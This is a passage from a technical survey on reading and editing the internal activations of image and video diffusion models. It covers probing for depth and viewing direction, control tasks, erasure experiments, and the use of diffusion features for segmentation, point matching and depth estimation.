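In *DiffusionBrowser*, Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to predict intrinsic maps from a model's activations during generation. They generated 1,000 videos with Wan 2.1, a diffusion transformer, and fitted probes at different blocks and steps. The labels came from DiffusionRenderer, a network that estimates intrinsic maps from video. Because DiffusionRenderer is itself built on video diffusion models, its maps may be unusually easy to predict from Wan's activations.

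The probes' accuracy on base colour (albedo), depth and normals levelled off around steps 5 to 15 of 50, and around blocks 10 to 20 of 30. Accuracy on the ordinary colours of the finished video kept rising in later steps and later blocks. In the last blocks, depth and normals became harder to read, which suggests that those blocks mainly refine appearance.

Hong and colleagues also trained a larger, nonlinear decoder on the same activations. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where a rise of 3 means roughly half the squared error.

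| Property | Linear, step 2 | Linear, step 10 | Nonlinear, step 2 | Nonlinear, step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished colours | 14.7 | 19.6 | 14.8 | 20.2 |
| Base colour | 13.9 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 17.3 |
| Depth | 14.5 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Normals | 18.9 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 20.5 |
| Metallicity | 11.0 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| Roughness | 15.6 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 17.7 |

The early plateau for depth is partly due to the limits of the linear probe. Between steps 2 and 10, the nonlinear decoder improved by 3 decibels while the linear one improved by only 1.2, so the activations were still gaining usable depth information. Metallicity, a material property, was hard to decode linearly at every one of these steps.

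This experiment also comes closer to a comparison that Chen and colleagues did not make, between the activations and the model's own clean-image estimate. At step 5, Hong and colleagues decoded that estimate and ran a video depth estimator on it, which scored 11.6 for depth, against 15.5 for the linear probe on the activations. But DiffusionRenderer scored only 5.2 for depth on the same estimate, which is worse than a uniform mid-grey map could do, so a mismatch in depth scale may explain part of the gap. The gap was much smaller for normals, 18.5 against 19.5. Neither estimator had been retrained on half-formed videos.

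Hong and colleagues then edited the activations to change the decoded maps, for example to give them a different base colour or stronger depth edges. Some videos changed as intended, but there is no overall success rate that can be compared with the results of Chen and colleagues' 1,855 interventions. Flipping the normals to physically implausible directions failed, and a sphere added to one scene gradually dissolved as denoising continued.

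## Whether a probe has found 3D structure or image cues

As Hong and colleagues' failure to flip the normals shows, being able to read a property doesn't mean being able to change it. A successful probe often gets credit for four different claims at once:

1. The property is computable from the activations, meaning that some function recovers it, however complicated.
2. The activations hold it in a simple form. A linear map recovers it, ideally the same map for every scene.
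3. Later layers depend on it, so removing it changes what they compute.
4. It controls the output. Setting it to a new value changes the picture to match.

A linear probe's score is evidence only about whether a property such as depth can be computed from the activations and whether it is encoded there in a simple form. Any activations that preserve the photograph meet the first condition, because a good depth estimator can compute depth from a photograph. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a dispute between researchers who want probes to be as simple as possible and others who argue for the most complex probe available. Both sides have a point, because a powerful probe is a good test of whether the property can be computed but a weak test of whether its encoding is simple.

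Even a simple depth probe may be responding to height in the frame, blur or apparent size, which correlate with depth in most photographs. These are image cues, which can be measured on the flat picture without working out the scene. Since all depth estimates from a single picture rely on such cues, the useful question is whether the activations hold information about the scene that stays correct when the usual relation between cue and scene changes.

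### Control tasks, and what to use for images

Probes can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurred. Language models don't learn these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

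A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved the score on real tags but made the probe much better at memorising random ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. A probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if the activations identify the word "dog", so a high control score can also mean that the activations carry word identity very clearly.

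Belinkov notes that it isn't obvious how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. For images, the nearest equivalent to word identity is probably position in the grid. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two position-based controls for language models. One gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Applied to a depth probe, the shuffle would swap depth values between pictures at the same grid position, so the probe could learn only the average depth map.

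Such a control matters for Stable Diffusion because Loos and Linhardt could easily read position from the lower-resolution blocks, including the second decoder stage, where Zhan and colleagues got their best scores. Position was also detectable without a probe, since activations from similar places in two unrelated photographs resembled each other.

Loos and Linhardt also found that activations at the corners of the grid resemble each other whatever the picture shows there. To check whether image content was responsible, they compared the same image regions at the edge of the network's input and away from it. The corner similarity rose only when the regions were at the edge. Results for the rest of the border were inconclusive. A salient-object probe could learn to label this corner pattern "background" and be right most of the time.

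The other oddity is a small patch, usually 2×2 positions, where the activation vectors are abnormally long. About 25% of the images in Stable Diffusion 1.5 had at least one. The patches stayed in the same place across layers but moved between images, timesteps and models. An unusually long vector can make a linear depth probe predict an extreme depth where the scene has no bump. Loos and Linhardt suggest that these patches may store information about the whole image. If so, a probe could succeed there without using any information about that part of the scene. Loos and Linhardt did not measure how much these effects distort a depth probe, so their findings are a reason to add controls but can't be used to correct earlier scores.

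When a probe compares marked regions, the masks can also reveal the answer. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) controls for this by replacing the pictures with random pixels under the same masks and measuring what the masks contribute on their own.

### Two spheres that never move in the picture

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Peize Ding removed image position as a cue. Ding rendered 48 scenes, each with a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor. For every camera position, the renderer solved for the focal length and camera orientation that put the centres of the spheres on the same two pixels. The spheres' apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the view of the floor still change as the camera moves.

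The probe predicts the viewing direction $\alpha$, the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the line joining the spheres. Ding averaged each model's activations over a small square inside each sphere and fitted a linear map from these features to $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$. Predicting the cosine and sine works better than predicting the angle directly because 359° and 1° are neighbouring directions but far apart as numbers. Random guessing gives an average error of 90°.

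The baseline was a small nonlinear network that received only measurements of the image: the areas and centres of the spheres' outlines, and the size, offset and spread of their shadows. If it does as well as the probe on the models' activations, the probe's success is not evidence that the activations encode anything beyond these image cues.

Ding fitted every decoder on 33 scenes with cameras on six circular paths, then tested them on 8 other scenes with cameras on four ellipses, parts of which ran where no training camera had been. Ding counted a test view as inside the training range if its distance to the nearest training camera was less than a quarter of the distance between the spheres, and as outside if it was at least half.

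| Source of the features | Training | Error inside range | Error outside range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | Diffusion transformer | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Diffusion transformer | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion transformer | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion U-Net | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | Images without captions | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 2.1° | 6.2° |
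| CLIP | Matching images and captions | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | Matching images and captions | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Measured geometry, nonlinear | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |
| Measured geometry, linear | – | 9.3° | 101.6° |

Inside the range, the nonlinear geometry decoder is as good as the models, so an ordinary probing study couldn't have distinguished them. Outside it, the error stays within about 8° for seven of the eight models but rises to 63° for the nonlinear geometry decoder. The linear geometry decoder does worse than guessing, which means its answers are systematically reversed. Linear maps fitted to the models' input, before the first block, also fail outside the range, with errors of 73° to 98°. So the networks' own processing puts direction into a form that a linear map can extend to new camera positions. Half of the eight models don't generate images, so this doesn't require training to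 denoise.

The "outside" cameras are new to the probe, but the models may have seen many similar views in training. This doesn't undermine the test, which is about how the activations represent direction.

### The floor, cylinders and cubes

The geometry decoders were at a disadvantage because they received no measurements of the floor or the shading, both of which the networks could use. In Ding's variants of the scenes, varying the light from scene to scene hardly changed the result (8.1° for PixArt-α outside the range), but varying the floor raised PixArt-α's error from 6.5° to 39.8° and DINOv2's from 6.8° to 16.7°. At least for PixArt-α, a good part of the success on spheres seems to have depended on every scene having the same kind of checkered floor.

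The readouts also failed on some shapes. With cylinders, PixArt-α's error was 3.0° inside the range and 67.8° outside. With cubes whose faces lined up with the pair of objects, it was 3.5° and 34.3°. DINOv2 failed in the same way on both shapes. Ding's explanation is that the visible top of a cylinder, or the visible faces of such a cube, indicate the direction reliably among the training cameras but also change with the camera's height. Every test view outside the range was from a height missing from the training views near the same direction. The linear map had apparently relied on the surface cue, which gave the wrong direction at these new heights. When Ding turned the cubes out of line with the pair, the cue became useless and PixArt-α's error outside the range fell to 9.8°, though DINOv2's was still 31.7°.

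This is direct evidence that a linear probe on a large vision model will use an image cue if the training pictures contain a reliable one. Camera height and distance from the training range always changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

When shape, colour, floor and light all varied, PixArt-α's error outside the range was 58.5° and DINOv2's was 34.3°. At a slightly higher noise level, increasing the number of training scenes from 33 to 132 halved PixArt-α's error on the familiar circles, from 21.3° to 10.6°, but only lowered it from 35.9° to 32.0° on the ellipses.

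### One plane for all scenes

A readout can succeed even if direction is mixed up with much else in the activations. Ding therefore also ran the prediction the other way, from direction to activations. Let $\tilde{h}$ be the difference between the two spheres' features, minus its average along the camera path. The fit is

$$\tilde{h}(\alpha) \approx W \begin{bmatrix} \cos\alpha \\ \sin\alpha \end{bmatrix}$$

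where $W$ has two columns and is the same for every scene. The columns span a plane in activation space, and as the camera goes around the spheres, the predicted feature travels around a closed loop in that plane.

In PixArt-α, this plane accounted for 71% of the variance of $\tilde{h}$ in test scenes. A plane fitted to only one sphere's features accounted for 5%, so the code lies in the relation between the two objects. The share jumps from 42% after block 5 to 71% after block 6, of blocks numbered 0 to 27. It is this high partly because all views of a scene used the same noise. With fresh noise for each view, the share drops to 34%.

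Finding a plane within one scene would be weak evidence that the model represents an abstract angle, because almost anything that varies smoothly as the camera circles an object has a component that follows $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$. It is more surprising that one plane fits all the sphere scenes. This still isn't proof, since, as Ding points out, an image cue that varied with direction in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane.

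A strong plane doesn't guarantee an accurate readout, either. Of the eight models, Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest plane (87%) but the largest error outside the range. MAE and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had much weaker planes (53% and 52%) but were the most accurate inside the range.

For scans of real household objects, the shared plane disappeared. It accounted for at most 14% of the variance in any model, and only 4% in PixArt-α. Each pair of objects still had its own plane, which accounted for about a quarter of the variance in PixArt-α, but readouts fitted to one pair failed outside that pair's camera range. Readouts fitted across all pairs did better in some models. Outside the range, the error was 14.4° for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 21.8° for MAE, while PixArt-α (94.4°) and Stable Diffusion 3 (107.7°) were worse than guessing. With only 8 test scenes per variant, the ranking of models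 is uncertain, but the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and both PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 is too large to dismiss.

### Removing a property

One can test whether later layers depend on a property by removing it from the activations and seeing what the model gets worse at. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, then removed the directions it used from the activations. They repeated this on what was left until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words.

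Removing any directions from BERT's activations may lower its accuracy, so the comparison is with removing the same number of random directions. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%, while removing random directions cut it to 56%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy, although a probe could read that property with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. The activations held this information in a simple form, but later layers did not use it to predict words.

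The removal method was crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests, and in two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. Its run for detailed parts of speech deleted 765 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, which left little information of any kind. A more precise method deleted 45 directions and lowered word accuracy to 65%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 94%. The part-of-speech finding therefore holds up, but the effect is much smaller.

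### Erasing and turning the plane in PixArt-α

Ding ran the same kind of test on PixArt-α at block 6. For the activations inside each sphere, Ding replaced the coordinates in the plane with the training average, then decoded the direction at later blocks using decoders fitted to unedited activations.

| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at last block | Change in predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
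| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Erase the direction plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Erase six other major directions | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| Turn the direction plane by 180° | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |

Erasing the six other directions barely affected the decoded viewing direction, even though they accounted for at least as much of the variance as the plane. The information about viewing direction at block 7 therefore came largely through the plane. Most of the damage from erasing the plane was gone by the last block, so the network must also get this information from elsewhere, perhaps from the floor and background, which Ding left untouched.

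Ding tested a narrower kind of dependence than Elazar and colleagues, who measured how well the model performed its task after the erasure. Ding measured whether later probes could still read the direction. Erasing the plane changed the model's noise prediction, which is its actual task, far less than erasing the six other directions did. The experiment shows where the direction information flows, but not that PixArt-α needs it to denoise well.

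Turning the plane by 180° did not have the expected effect of making later blocks carry the opposite direction. The decoded angle at block 7 was about halfway between the old direction and the new one, and it drifted back to the old one in later blocks.

Ding then tried to turn the camera in generated pictures. Ding converted 16 renders to noisy codes by DDIM inversion, and the model could faithfully regenerate 8 of them. At every step of regeneration, Ding held the plane's coordinates in blocks 2 to 12 at values 90° or 180° away from the true direction. The spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture changed, but the view moved by 1° to 2° on average and 7° at most.

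Another attempt adjusted the noisy code instead of the activations to move the readout towards the target direction. This could bring the readout within 10° of the target, but the picture kept its viewpoint and the spheres changed colour. The spheres fill 5% of the code but received 42% of the adjustment. Apparently, it was easier to change the readout by recolouring the spheres than by redrawing the floor in a new perspective.

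Viewing direction in PixArt-α can be computed for simple scenes, has a simple form there, and passes through the plane to later blocks, but the plane doesn't control the picture. This negative result is limited because Ding edited activations only at the spheres, while the picture's perspective depends mostly on everything around them. Chen and colleagues, whose edits did move the main object, adjusted activations across the whole grid. Ding's generation also started from an inverted copy of the original view, which already favours that view. Editing the floor and background as well, and starting from fresh noise, would better test whether any internal code for viewpoint controls the output.

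### Does a layer add anything to the model's own estimate?

Erasing and steering test use. A separate control asks whether the activations contain anything beyond what the model already shows in its clean-image estimate.

Recent work suggests that video models represent physical properties of a scene. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that linear probes recover quantities such as direction of motion and gravity much better from activations than from the noisy input. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found that probes could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones with about 81% accuracy, while the autoencoder's code for the same videos gave no signal.

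Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, argues that these comparisons use too weak a baseline. The model computes its clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$ from a layer's activations $a$ and the noisy input $x_t$. Processing can't create information, so for any property $y$ of the finished result,

$$I(y;\, \hat{x}_0) \le I(y;\, a, x_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In this sense the activations and input always contain at least as much as the estimate. A claim worth testing is that a layer helps predict $y$ even after an equally flexible, equally well-tuned readout has extracted what it can from the estimate:

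$$\text{gain} = R^2(\text{estimate and layer}) - R^2(\text{estimate})$$

with $R^2$ the share of variance predicted correctly.

Ghorbani ran the test on models that turn a sentence into six seconds of human movement. These models output joint positions, so one can calculate exactly whether a body is balanced, off the ground or falling at the right rate, both in the finished motion and in every intermediate estimate. The main data were 9,000 motions from two versions of MDM and from MotionDiffuse, which is built differently. Separate runs generated enough jumps to study falling.

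Tuning the readouts on both sides removed the advantage of MDM's internal layers over its estimate. The usual comparison had seemed to reveal hidden knowledge in those layers. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final balance with an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for balance calculated directly from the estimate and 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate. The table gives the scores for the 50-step version of MDM at the same point; the score for flight is AUC.

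| Property of the final motion | Estimate | Layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| In flight or not | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate of jumps | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

In all three models, no layer added more than 0.01 to the $R^2$ for balance or flight. An insensitive test could also produce this result, so Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the layer, strong enough to raise the $R^2$ for balance by 0.005, and the procedure detected it.

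The fall rate of jumps is an exception. In both versions of MDM, the layer added about 0.08 early in generation. This gain had roughly halved by 40% of the way through and was below 0.02 by 60%, as the estimate caught up. In MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two refits.

The amount of training data also mattered. With 25 training prompts, balance calculated directly from the estimate scored 0.783 and the tuned readout of the layer scored 0.617. With about 200 prompts, the readout scored well above the direct calculation. More training data alone can change whether a probe with hundreds of inputs outperforms a one-number baseline.

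Ghorbani also re-examined the video result and found, as Esmati and colleagues had, that linear readouts of the autoencoder's code could barely tell possible from impossible videos. But a linear readout of how much each region changed from frame to frame, ignoring the sign of the change, picked the possible video out of a matched pair 78% of the time. The code therefore already contains the signal, but in a form that a linear probe can't use. The transformer may still make the signal much easier to read, but that would be evidence that it simplifies the signal's form, not that it adds information.

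For image models, the equivalent test would be to fit the same kind of depth readout to the clean-image estimate, with and without a layer's activations. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues made that comparison. The result for motion may not carry over, because a small network can learn the short formula that gives balance from joint positions, but getting depth from pixels takes a long calculation. A small readout of a blurry picture would therefore probably predict depth less accurately than a probe on the activations, even if the picture contained the same information.

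## Diffusion activations as general-purpose visual features

Much of the research on diffusion activations aims to use them for practical tasks, such as segmenting photographs, matching points between them or estimating depth. The network has often already learned most of what these tasks require from the huge collection of pictures it was trained on. Success on these tasks is good evidence that the activations hold useful information in an accessible form, but much weaker evidence that the generator relies on that information.

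### One pass through a noised photograph

The usual method extracts features from a real photograph without generating a new image. Noise is mixed into the photograph (or its compressed code, for a latent model) in the amount used during training at a chosen timestep $t$. The denoiser then runs once. Its noise estimate is discarded, and the activations of one or more layers are kept as a description of each part of the photograph.

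Noise is added to the photograph because the network was trained on noisy inputs, even though this destroys some information. In *CleanDIFT*, Stracke, Baumann and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion a clean photograph with a timestep that implied noise, and the resulting features were worse at matching points than those from a properly noised photograph. Setting the timestep close to zero avoids the mismatch, but then the network only has to remove fine grain, which requires little understanding of what the picture shows. Too much noise leaves hardly any of the picture. A moderate amount presumably forces the network to work out the larger structure while leaving enough of the picture to make that possible.

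Middle layers tend to work best for a similar reason. The first decoder layers of a U-Net have a very coarse grid, and the last ones have to produce the noise estimate, so they deal mostly with texture. Transformers show a comparable pattern, although their grid stays the same size throughout. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) found in *Representation Alignment for Generation* that a linear classifier recognised object types best from block 20 of a 28-block model, and that its accuracy fell quickly after that.

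The best setting also depends on the task. In *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) found that large objects become readable at higher noise levels and from coarser layers than small ones. The table gives the best timesteps for Stable Diffusion 2.1 reported by Stracke and colleagues, and by Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*.

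| Task | Best timestep (of 1,000) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, with a linear probe | 299 | Stracke and colleagues |
| Matching the same part on different objects | 261 | Tang and colleagues |
| Labelling each pixel with an object type | about 100 | Stracke and colleagues |
| Following objects through a video | 51 | Tang and colleagues |
| Matching points in two images of one scene | 0 | Tang and colleagues |

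Even depth has no single best timestep. Zhan and colleagues' question about which of two regions is farther away worked best at 60.

### Segmentation from a few dozen labelled images

Baranchuk and colleagues started from diffusion models trained without labels on bedrooms, cats, horses or faces. They hired an annotator to label every pixel in a few dozen photographs, using fine categories such as mane, hoof and saddle. For each pixel, they joined the activations from five decoder blocks at timesteps 50, 150 and 250, which gave 8,448 numbers. Ten small nonlinear networks each predicted the pixel's category from these numbers, and their combined votes determined the final label.

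The score is mean intersection over union. For each category, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to that category by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages the results across categories. The other methods in the table include MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, and SwAV, which learns to describe different views of one image consistently. Baranchuk and colleagues trained both on the same images as the diffusion models. The method in the last row uses a network that converts photographs into the internal code of a StyleGAN generator.

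| Features | Bedrooms (40 labelled images) | Faces (20) | Cats (30) | Horses (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| MAE | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| SwAV | 42.4 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 |
| GAN encoder | 22.4 | 53.9 | 32.0 | 26.7 |

The diffusion features' lead over MAE on faces and cats is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and each of these test sets has only 20 or 30 images. Their lead over the GAN encoder is very large on every dataset except faces. With 20 labelled horse images instead of 30, the diffusion features still scored 63.8, and with 10 they scored 56.9.

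Few-label segmentation has since moved beyond single domains such as bedrooms. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) trained a general segmentation model without labels, then fine-tuned its decoder on 100 labelled images. The fine-tuned model reached 93.5% of the recall of a reference model trained on 100,000 labelled images. UnSAM, an earlier segmenter also first trained without labels, reached 90.7% under the same protocol, so most of this label efficiency isn't specific to Diffuse2Seg.

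### Matching points without training anything

Tang and colleagues used no classifier at all. Given a point $p_1$ in one image, such as a cat's left ear, their method looks for the point in a second image with the most similar activation:

$$p_2 = \arg\min_{p}\, d\big(F_1(p_1),\, F_2(p)\big)$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two images' activation maps, enlarged by interpolation, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To reduce the effect of noise, they averaged the activations of eight noisy copies of each image. They called the resulting features DIFT.

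The main test was SPair-71k, a set of image pairs with matching points marked on two different objects of the same type. A predicted point counts as correct if it falls within a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box from the marked point. Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP both learned from the LAION collection of captioned images, but Stable Diffusion got 59.5% of the points right and OpenCLIP got 41.4%. ADM, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels, got 52.0%. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, was trained on the same images and got 36.7%. Because the models in each pair had such similar training data, the gaps probably come from the training method or the architecture. The autoencoder's code did about ten times worse than the full model, so most of the matching ability must come from the denoiser.

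The method involves no training, but it still uses some labels. Tang and colleagues chose the timestep and layer by testing them on SPair-71k, and they put the object's category in the prompt. An empty prompt lowered the score by only about 2 points. The same settings also carried over to a set of bird photographs, where Stable Diffusion scored 83.5% and OpenCLIP 67.5%, so tuning to one benchmark doesn't explain the result.

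A model can score well on SPair-71k even if it represents 3D shape poorly, because the benchmark largely rewards matching parts by type. Matching by type is apparently why Stable Diffusion confused chair legs in El Banani and colleagues' test.

### Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 make different mistakes

DINOv2, the successor to DINO, closed most of the gap. In *A Tale of Two Features* (2023), Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 57.2% on SPair-71k and DINOv2 scored 55.6%. The difference was much larger in some categories. Stable Diffusion led by 53.3% to 24.2% on televisions, and DINOv2 led by 68.2% to 55.0% on people.

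Stable Diffusion's matches were also smoother than DINOv2's: nearby points in one image usually matched nearby points in the other. On a measure of how abruptly matches change from pixel to pixel, Stable Diffusion scored 5.90 and DINOv2 scored 10.15, while the correct matches scored 3.40. DINOv2's matches were often more precise where they were right, but they had errors scattered among them.

The paper combined the two by scaling each model's feature vector to length one and joining them end to end with equal weight. The cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the two models' similarities, so a point scores well only if it is a reasonable match under both. This raised the score to 64.0%. In about 31% of cases exactly one of the two models was right, and always picking the right one would have given about 71%. Averaging therefore achieved roughly half of the possible gain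 over the better single model.

### Features without the noise

Stracke and colleagues asked how much of a diffusion activation describes the added noise instead of the picture. They compared the features of a noised photograph with those of the noise alone and found that the noise explained a substantial part of the variance even at timestep 261, the one Tang and colleagues had used.

To extract features without adding noise, CleanDIFT trains a copy of Stable Diffusion that receives the clean photograph and no timestep. The frozen original receives noised versions of the same photograph. Small add-on networks, which receive the timestep as input, translate the copy's activations into the original's, and training makes the two as similar as possible. Because the copy has to serve every timestep and never sees the noise, it learns to keep the information that comes from the photograph. Fine-tuning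 took 30 minutes on one GPU and used no task labels.

On SPair-71k, the clean features scored 61.4%, compared with 59.6% for DIFT with its eight-copy averaging. For depth in indoor photographs, a linear probe's error fell from 0.469 metres on the noisy features to 0.444 on the clean ones. (These errors aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 0.47, which is on MiDaS's relative scale.) A probe trained on the noisy features and applied unchanged to the clean ones had an error of 0.453 metres, so the old depth readout was still valid and noise had been increasing its error.

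DINOv2 is still well ahead on this test, with an error of 0.344. The gap is much larger than the one El Banani and colleagues found using nonlinear probes that combined several layers. A likely reason is that Stable Diffusion's depth information is spread over several layers or takes a less linear form, though the two studies also differed in data and DINOv2 model size.

### Turning Stable Diffusion into a depth estimator

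Diffusion models become much more useful for visual tasks when their weights are fine-tuned. In *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Ke, Obukhov and colleagues (2023) turned Stable Diffusion 2 into a depth estimator called Marigold. They kept the autoencoder unchanged and used it to encode both the photograph and its depth map, which they copied into three channels to match the format of a colour image. The U-Net receives the clean code of the photograph alongside a noisy code of the depth map, and learns to remove the noise from the depth code. At test time, it starts from pure noise and generates a depth map that fits the photograph.

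Fine-tuning used 74,000 computer-generated images, whose depth is known exactly at every pixel, and took two and a half days on one consumer graphics card. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true depth, after correcting for unknown scale and shift. DPT and HDN are specialised depth networks, like MiDaS.

| Model | Images with depth labels | Rooms (NYUv2) | Streets (KITTI) | Mixed scenes (DIODE) |
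|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDaS | 2 million | 11.1 | 23.6 | 33.2 |
| DPT | 1.4 million | 9.8 | 10.0 | 18.2 |
| HDN | 300,000 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 24.6 |
| Marigold | 74,000 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 30.8 |

Marigold was trained without real depth maps, and it had the lowest error on four of five benchmarks, all except DIODE. These results average ten runs per photograph. A single run gave an error of 6.0 on NYUv2 and 10.5 on KITTI.

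Ke and colleagues attributed the result to the generator's rich visual knowledge, which their protocol was designed to preserve. Much of that protocol proved unnecessary. In *Fine-Tuning Image-Conditional Diffusion Models is Easier than You Think*, Martin Garcia, Abou Zeid and colleagues (2024) found that a small fix to the sampling schedule let such a model produce its depth map in one step, more than 200 times faster than the best earlier configuration and about as accurately. They then dropped the denoising objective and trained the one-step model directly on the error in its depth or surface-normal map. The resulting model beat the other diffusion-based estimators. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion directly in the same way came close to the best of those estimators.

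So Stable Diffusion's weights are a very good starting point for learning depth, but the gradual denoising of a depth map wasn't what made Marigold work. *Marigold* (2025) later extended the fine-tuning protocol to other kinds of image analysis, and *Marigold V2* (2026) returned to depth with diffusion transformers.

### How much the labels explain

A fine-tuned depth estimator learns from both its original training and its fine-tuning labels, and their contributions are hard to separate. An ablation by Ke and colleagues shows that the labels matter a great deal. Starting from the same weights, Marigold had an error of 13.9% on indoor validation images when fine-tuned only on synthetic street scenes, and 5.7% when fine-tuned on synthetic interiors.

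One reply is that the model must already have contained nearly everything, because these methods need so little data or so few new parameters. This argument is much stronger in some cases than in others.

The case for crediting the features themselves is strongest for Tang and colleagues, who trained nothing and used labels only to pick a timestep and a layer and to name the object's category in the prompt. It is also fairly strong for Baranchuk and colleagues, though their method uses more labels and larger classifiers than "40 labelled images" suggests. Each 256×256 image supplies 65,536 labelled pixels, and with 8,448 inputs and 128 hidden units, the first layer of each of the ten classifiers has over a million weights. But they tested other features with the same labels and the same kind of classifier, and the GAN encoder's features scored only 22.4 on bedrooms, against 49.4 for the diffusion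 features, so the difference has to come from the features. Making the classifiers twice as wide or twice as deep changed the results very little.

The reply is weak for Marigold, which was trained on 74,000 densely labelled images with every weight in the U-Net free to change. Marigold beat networks trained on far more labels, which suggests that pretraining helped, but those networks had different architectures and mostly real, imperfect depth data. Training the same U-Net from random weights on the same images would be a cleaner comparison. Du and colleagues' untrained control failed to produce normals, but only its small adapters could learn, so the result doesn't show whether full fine-tuning needs pretraining.

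Even a perfect version of the reply would show only that the information is present and easy to extract. DINOv2 supports all the same tasks but can't generate images, so usefulness for segmentation or depth doesn't show that a network needs the information for generation. To show that, researchers have to change the activations during generation, as Chen and colleagues and Ding did.

### Giving the generator better features

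Yu and colleagues came at the question of use from another side. They changed what a diffusion transformer represents while it was still learning, and measured whether its pictures improved. Their method, REPA, shows the clean training image to a frozen DINOv2 and the noisy version to the transformer. A small network $h_\phi$ translates the transformer's activation $a_n$ at each of the $N$ patches, and an extra term in the loss rewards similarity to DINOv2's feature $y_n$ for the same patch:

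$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}\big(y_n,\, h_\phi(a_n)\big)$$

Yu and colleagues measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of a recognition network. A lower FID is better. Without REPA, their largest transformer reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million training steps. With REPA, it reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps, over 17 times sooner. The improvement in the final FID with classifier-free guidance was more modest, from 2.06 to 1.80.

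Without outside guidance, the transformer still learns features that resemble DINOv2's, and the resemblance increases with model size and training time. But even after the full 7 million training steps, its features were far worse than DINOv2's for recognising objects. Yu and colleagues concluded that learning good internal features is a main bottleneck in training a generator. The speed-up supports this and suggests that such features help with denoising when the model has them. It doesn't show how much a model trained without guidance relies on the weaker features it develops.

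Features that are better for classification may not produce better images. In a 24-block transformer, moving the alignment from block 8 to block 16 raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the aligned block from 68.1% to 71.1%, but worsened the FID from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that the later blocks need to be free to work on fine detail. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) found that the alignment loss and the denoising loss push the weights in similar directions early in training but in opposing directions later, and so recommends stopping the alignment early.

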